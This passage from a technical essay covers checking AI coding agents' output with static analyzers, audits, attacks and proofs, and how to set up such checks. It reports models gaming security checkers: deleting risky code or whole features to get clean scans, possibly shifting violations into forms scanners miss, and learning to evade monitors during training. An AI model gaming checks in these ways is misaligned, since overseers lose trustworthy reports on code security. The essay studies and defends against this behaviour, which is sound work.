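The results also don't show that the model learned to hide violations. The score counts a program as a failure whether it is insecure or broken, and a small model trained on 655 tasks for 50 rounds may just be memorizing them. The grading somewhat favors FALCON, since the hidden tests run the program just as FALCON's attacks do, and Le's team built FALCON. The static analyzer was a research tool, so Semgrep or CodeQL might do better or worse as a reward.

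Using a static analyzer does not always produce such a gap. Le's team gave CodeQL's findings to GPT-5.4 mini for five rounds without training the model. The share of programs that CodeQL accepted rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share that passed the hidden tests rose by 6.7.

### Older methods that deleted the risky lines

Researchers had often judged secure-coding methods by running CodeQL on the output and testing functionality on a separate set of tasks. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran both kinds of check on the same programs. It tested four methods on models that are now old, such as CodeLlama-7B and GPT-4o. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on examples of secure and insecure code, CodeGuard+ restricts which words the model may choose as it writes, and PromSec is the Bandit-guided method described earlier.

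CodeQL rated nearly all the programs secure, including those from models without any security method. Dai's team then read a sample of programs from a model trained for security with SVEN and judged 21 of them insecure. CodeQL had flagged 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and another scanner, Bearer, 9. Each scanner missed most of the insecure programs, but there is no matching sample from the untrained model, so the training may not be the reason.

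Much of the apparent security came from code that no longer worked. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder had written 146 programs that worked but were insecure. The table covers those that triggered no alerts but also no longer worked after a method changed them. The deletion counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Secure according to the scanners, but broken | Of these, risky code deleted |
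|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 (75%) |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 (68%) |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 (92%) |

In one case the method left only the imports and the function's first line. A few of the other programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated, or had nothing to do with the request.

PromSec was the only one of the four with a scanner in its loop, and it had the highest share of deletions. But the other three also deleted code in most of these cases, so the scanner can't fully explain the deletions. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) later retested three of the methods. CodeQL accepted 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but only 15.5% both worked and passed every analyzer.

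Wu found a similar conflict between benchmarks when retesting SafeCoder and a related method, ProSec, on three models each. The safety score rose in all six comparisons on CyberSecEval, which scores safety with a built-in checker, but fell in all six on CWEval, which runs security tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SafeCoder, it rose from 61.5% to 67.9% on CyberSecEval and fell from 33.6% to 19.5% on CWEval. The models also wrote less working code, which may account for some of the failed security tests.

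*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) still uses CodeQL as a judge, but calls the result a proxy and adds a second analyzer and a manual inspection of 40 programs.

### Accident, learned avoidance and intent

People who say that a model "games" a checker may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The claim that assumes the least is that optimization exploits gaps in the checker by accident. Training makes high-scoring programs more common, and some of them score well for the wrong reason. This clearly happens with static checkers. Yao's and Liu's teams both saw models end up writing no code, and Le's 3B model got worse while its reward rose. These results could occur without the model having any representation of the checker.

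A stronger claim is that the model learns to avoid detection by shifting its violations into forms the checker misses. In the opening example, this happens in 15 of the 30 programs. To show that a model has learned to do this, researchers would have to use an independent oracle to count undetected violations on the same tasks before and after training, and find an increase. None of the studies of static checkers reports such a count. Le's results are consistent with learned avoidance, but also with broken code or memorization. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models can learn to evade other kinds of monitor during training.

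The strongest claim is that a model knowingly evades the checker. Evidence for this could be a model that writes hidden violations only when told which checker will run, or reasoning in which it plans to evade the rules. The training studies contain no such evidence for static checkers. Most of their models are also small, so the studies can't show what a much more capable model would do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise describes its own models as too weak to actively manipulate a measure, says that later models might do so, and warns against extrapolating its results to them.

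The model's intent would matter to a team that relies on a checker as a gate, because a model that evades the checker on purpose could also choose which violations to hide.

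## Setting up and testing a check on an agent's code

When an agent's change passes a check, the team usually can't tell whether the code complies, the rules have a gap, or the model has learned to write around them. The team can still set up the check so that it matters less which of these is true, and can measure how many violations get through.

### Setting up the gate

It is best to start with the policies that a compiler, a build file or a list of allowed packages can enforce exactly, so that the scanner has fewer to approximate.

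The team should then run the remaining rules over a few hundred recent changes without blocking anything, and have someone judge whether the alerts are right. Only rules whose alerts are nearly always right should block a merge. Agents tend to obey even false alarms, as the models did when Semgrep flagged a required server setting, so a false alarm that blocks a merge can lead an agent to break working code. Alerts from the less precise rules can go to a reviewer instead of the agent.

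A rule about the form of code can be allowed to block code, even though it rejects some safe code, because the team's policy is about the form itself. The gate should also block when the checker can't parse a file or times out. Otherwise these failures can go unnoticed, as they did in most of the Semgrep runs that Tang's team checked.

The agent must not be able to change what counts as a pass. The rules, the build settings and the script that runs the checker should come from a branch the agent can't write to, and an owner should approve any change to them. Suppression comments are harder to protect because they are in the files the agent has to edit. Bandit's `--ignore-nosec` option makes it check lines with these comments anyway. The team can then list its approved exceptions in a separate file that only people can change.

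An agent can also get a clean scan by deleting the feature, as some did in Wynter's experiments, so the gate has to require that the feature and its tests remain. It should run the existing tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, require at least one test that fails if the new feature is missing, and show the reviewer which functions and tests a repair removed.

The gate should also rescan the whole change with every rule after a repair. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026), four Claude models repaired Python programs that they had written. Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding that the first scan had not reported.

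### Judging the results with a separate oracle

Finally, the team needs to judge the agent's code with a method that plays no part in guiding the agent. In Surikov's experiment, alerts fell by 57% when the models saw findings from CodeQL and Bandit, and by 42% when they saw only a language model's review. But Surikov counted the alerts with the same two scanners, so the extra 15 percentage points may reflect better security or just better compliance with those scanners.

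Le and colleagues measured this gap directly. In four runs, including the CodeQL run described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini had five rounds to repair its solutions to 119 tasks. The runs differed in their source of feedback, but all were graded with hidden tests of function and security.

| Source of feedback | Gain in programs it judged secure | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON (attacks, with separate checks on what happened) | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
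| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Security tests by a language model, which also set the expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |

A team that trusted the language model's own verdicts would have seen a 16-point improvement when the hidden tests showed none. Even FALCON's count rose eight points more than the hidden tests did, though the hidden tests also require working code. The CodeQL result is encouraging, but 6.7 points is only eight programs.

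### Measuring recall with planted violations

Published detection rates vary too much to predict what a checker will find in a given project. The team can measure its checker's detection rate by planting violations in its own repository, on branches that nobody will merge. Each violation should be a small, plausible change that breaks one policy, as confirmed by a test or an expert. The best models are violations from the project's own history, especially those an agent wrote. Whoever writes the planted violations shouldn't have read the checker's rules.

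Each planted violation also needs a repaired copy. A violation counts as found only if the checker flags it and that alert disappears in the repaired copy. Otherwise the test could credit the checker for an alert the violation didn't cause, as in those CVE benchmarks where scanners flagged repaired code as often as vulnerable code.

Here are invented results for a web service with four policies. The team planted ten violations of each policy and also ran the checks on 200 ordinary changes.

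| Policy and check | Plants found | Alerts on ordinary changes | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data layer doesn't import web code (import check) | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| No SQL built from user input (fixed-string rule) | 10 of 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Visitors can't reach files outside the upload folder (taint rule) | 4 of 10 | 24 | 3 |
| Customers see only their own invoices (no rule) | 0 of 10 | 0 | – |

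For the SQL rule, a correct alert means that the code lacks the required form, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

The checks found 24 of 40 plants, a recall of 60%. With so few plants, chance matters a lot. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much, where p is the measured share, n the number of plants and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

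If a check finds 24 of 40 planted violations (60%), the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 45% to 74%. With 160 planted violations and the same share found, the interval would narrow to 52–67%.

The overall 60% mostly reflects how many violations of each kind the team chose to plant, so it is not much use here. The separate rows for each kind are more useful but still uncertain. A checker with a recall of 74% would find ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so a perfect row shows only that recall is probably above 74%. By the same reasoning, a row with no finds shows that recall is probably below 26%.

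The checks raised 30 alerts on the 200 ordinary changes, or 0.15 per change. At ten minutes per alert, a team with 2,000 changes a week would spend 50 hours a week on alerts, 40 of them on alerts from the upload rule.

### Auditing changes that passed

Planted violations test a check only against mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the others, the team has to take a random sample of the changes that passed and examine each one with a security test, an attempted attack or an expert review.

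Suppose it audits 300 and finds no violations. If 1% of all passing changes broke a policy, the chance of drawing 300 compliant ones would be:

0.99^300 = 4.9%

The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. When no audit finds a problem, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits.

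| Violations found in 300 audits | Best estimate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

An audit also helps estimate recall on real violations. In the earlier example with 1,000 changes, the checker caught 10 violations and missed 10 others among the 941 changes it passed. An audit of 300 of those passes would find about 3 violations, which suggests about 9 among all 941. The estimated recall is then 10 / (10 + 9), or about 53%, close to the true 50%.

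The calculation assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they notice only 70% of violations, a clean audit of 300 puts the limit at about 1.4% instead of 1%. Planting a few violations in the sample shows what share they miss.

At 20 minutes each, 300 audits take 100 hours. A team could do 25 a week for twelve weeks, as long as the agent and the checks stay the same. It should also convert the violation rate into a number of violations, because at 2,000 merged changes a week, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 20 violations.

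### When to repeat the test

The team should restart the audit count from zero when the agent's model changes, because a new model makes different mistakes. The provider of a hosted model may update it, so the team should record the model version with every code change. The team should also retest after adding rules or upgrading the scanner, since an upgrade can lose detections as well as add them. A retest is also needed whenever the agent is under new pressure to pass, for example when it first sees the alerts, when the team starts generating several attempts and picking the one with the fewest alerts, or when a developer trains the model with the checker in the reward.

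Giving the agent a new kind of work may matter more than any of these. In *SPLASH*, the coding task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained 6%. An audit of an agent that writes report pages is therefore weak evidence of how securely it will write login code.

Rerunning the check on the planted violations takes little effort, so the team can do it after every change to the rules. But the rule writers will tune the rules to the violations they know about, so the team should keep some hidden from them and add new ones from each audit.

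### Security tests and attacks

If the audit shows that too much gets through, the team can add security tests, a language model's review or machine-checked proofs.

A security test runs the program on hostile input and checks that nothing bad happens. It can find violations that have no pattern in the code, and when the test fails, the team has a working example of the problem. However, *SPLASH* points out that ordinary projects don't have such tests, because whoever writes one must already know about the vulnerability.

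FALCON, the attack system built by Le and colleagues, automates this. They compared its detectors with other ways of judging programs on test cases with known answers:

| Method | Insecure cases found | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's fixed detectors, using a record of the run | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2, using a record of the run | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the source code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
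| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% |

The results in the top two rows are better than they would be in practice, because the benchmark supplied the inputs for the runs. In a real project, the system has to find the attack first. When coding agents used FALCON on SusVibes, the benchmark of realistic Python tasks, the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed the security criteria rose only from 20% to 25%.

Attacks can also raise false alarms if a script fakes a success. FALCON's checks for this rejected 11% of its scripts on SusVibes.

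Writing the attacks requires model calls, while running the detectors does not. Attacking is also far slower than scanning, as Pourleyli and colleagues found, so a team could run attacks only on changes that touch sensitive code. If no attack succeeds, the code may be secure or the attacks may have been too weak.

### Review by a language model

Unlike a pattern, a language model can judge what code is for. This is most useful for logic bugs, where the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A team can probably start with a plain request for a review and build something more elaborate only if that fails.

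Having a model read code is cheap. Le and colleagues report that a GPT-5.2 verdict costs $1.23 per program, but that appears to be the total for all 119 tasks, or about one cent each. A verdict used fewer than 1,600 tokens, so $1.23 per program would imply a price of nearly $800 per million tokens.

Checking false alarms costs more than running the model, and the number of false alarms varies widely. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged half of the secure cases in the table above. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, or 91%. The reviewed findings may not be typical of the rest, and the model is much stronger than GPT-5.2. But more than nine in ten of its 23,000 findings were still waiting for review, so even a precise model can produce more findings than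 people can check.

Comments can sway a reviewing model, so *SPLASH* removes them before its model reads a program, which is an easy step to copy. *SPLASH* also found that every method of judging code did badly when the task didn't state the security requirement. The reviewer should therefore get the written policies along with the code change.

A model's review is better used to choose what a person should look at than to block merges, because its verdicts vary and its false alarms can be frequent. Le's repair experiment showed zero gain, which is a reason not to have the agent keep revising its code until the reviewer approves.

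### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, not just the ones tested. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program as a theorem, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

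The usual objection to formal verification has been that proofs of real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much this has changed. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into theorems about every input up to a fixed size.

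EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 small test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks. Claude patched bugs along the way, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code.

The proofs are far too long for people to read. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions. People still need to read the theorems, but they can skip the proofs if the checker is sound.

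The theorems cover only single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor, and EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for the much more common x86 processors.

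It is harder to make sure that the theorem states what the team intends. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as termination. Only 1.9% referred to the separate specification. The method's prompt didn't ask for such statements, so the mistake is to treat "verified" as "correct".

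Vempaty and colleagues suggest rejecting any proof that doesn't refer to the specification, which takes under ten milliseconds to check. This rule is also syntactic, so it misses specifications that are too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their system, where every proof refers to a specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

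A proof can also be about the wrong program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on Etcd's method. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but Vempaty's results point the same way. Anthropic's approach avoids this problem by working on the compiled program, though it still relies on an accurate model of the processor and the operating system.

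For a team using a coding agent, proofs are most promising for small, stable components with a clear specification, such as a parser for untrusted files. They are less suited to a web page whose requirements change every week.

### Why the layers don't simply multiply

Suppose one check finds 50% of violations and another finds 70%. It is tempting to multiply the shares they miss and conclude that only 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% get past both. That holds only if the misses are independent. In general:

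Share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the first check misses 50 of 100 violations and the second misses 30. If the misses are independent, 15 violations get past both checks. If the first check also misses everything the second misses, 30 get through, and the first check adds nothing to the second.

Real checks tend to miss the same violations because some are hard for all of them to catch. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study of generated programs, Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable ones and CodeQL missed 66%. If those misses were independent, 30% of the vulnerable programs would have gotten past both tools. In fact 42% did, close to the 46% that would have if CodeQL had missed every program Semgrep missed.

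A team choosing a second layer should test it on the planted violations that the first one missed. Overall recall can mislead, because a check that finds only 30% of all violations is more useful than one that finds 70% if its 30% are violations that nothing else finds. A layer that works differently from the first is more likely to find such violations, which is one reason to prefer attacks over a second scanner. The team should also count the new layer's alerts on ordinary changes, since false alarms add up across layers.

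### Four policies for a web service

The web service with the invented test results is written in Python, and its agent makes 200 changes a week. The team has to decide how to enforce each of the four policies.

**The data layer doesn't import web code.** The build can enforce this rule. The team makes the data layer a separate package, prevents the agent from editing the package list, and runs the data layer's tests on a machine where the web code isn't installed. A forbidden import then fails, even if it comes through a third package, provided the tests load every file.

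**No SQL built from user input.** A pattern check can be allowed to block code that breaks this policy. The fixed-string rule found all ten planted violations, and the few harmless queries it rejects are easy to rewrite or list as exceptions. It covers only the database functions it names, so a second rule bans use of the database library outside the data layer. Within that layer, an owner reviews any new function that runs SQL.

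**Visitors can't reach files outside the upload folder.** For now, the team should let a pattern flag violations of this policy but not block merges. The taint rule found four of the ten violations the team planted, and 21 of its 24 alerts on other code were false. Reviewing those alerts takes about four hours a week and finds three real violations, and the team accepts that workload. Blocking merges on them would push the agent to rewrite 21 pieces of good code. The long-term fix is a single function that opens uploaded files and refuses any path outside the folder. A rule that bans every other way of opening files in that part of the service could then block merges, and the team could focus its attacks on that function.

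**Customers see only their own invoices.** A pattern alone can't check this, because the same query can be right on one page and wrong on another. The team writes tests that log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice by every available route. A language model given the written policy reviews each change to the invoice code and flags possible violations for a person to check. A simple rule can block any new invoice page that has no such test, though it can't check the quality of the test.

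| Policy | Main check | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Data layer imports | Build | Blocks |
| SQL | Fixed-string rule | Blocks |
| Upload folder | Taint rule | Flags for review |
| Invoices | Tests with two customers, then review | A failed test blocks, and the review only flags |

The team audits 25 random passing changes a week across the whole service. For the first month, it also audits every change to the invoice code, because no scanner rule covers that policy. It keeps those results separate so that they don't distort the random sample. If the extra audits find a leak that the tests missed, the team adds a test for that route. A person must then approve changes to the invoice code until the tests catch a new round of planted leaks.
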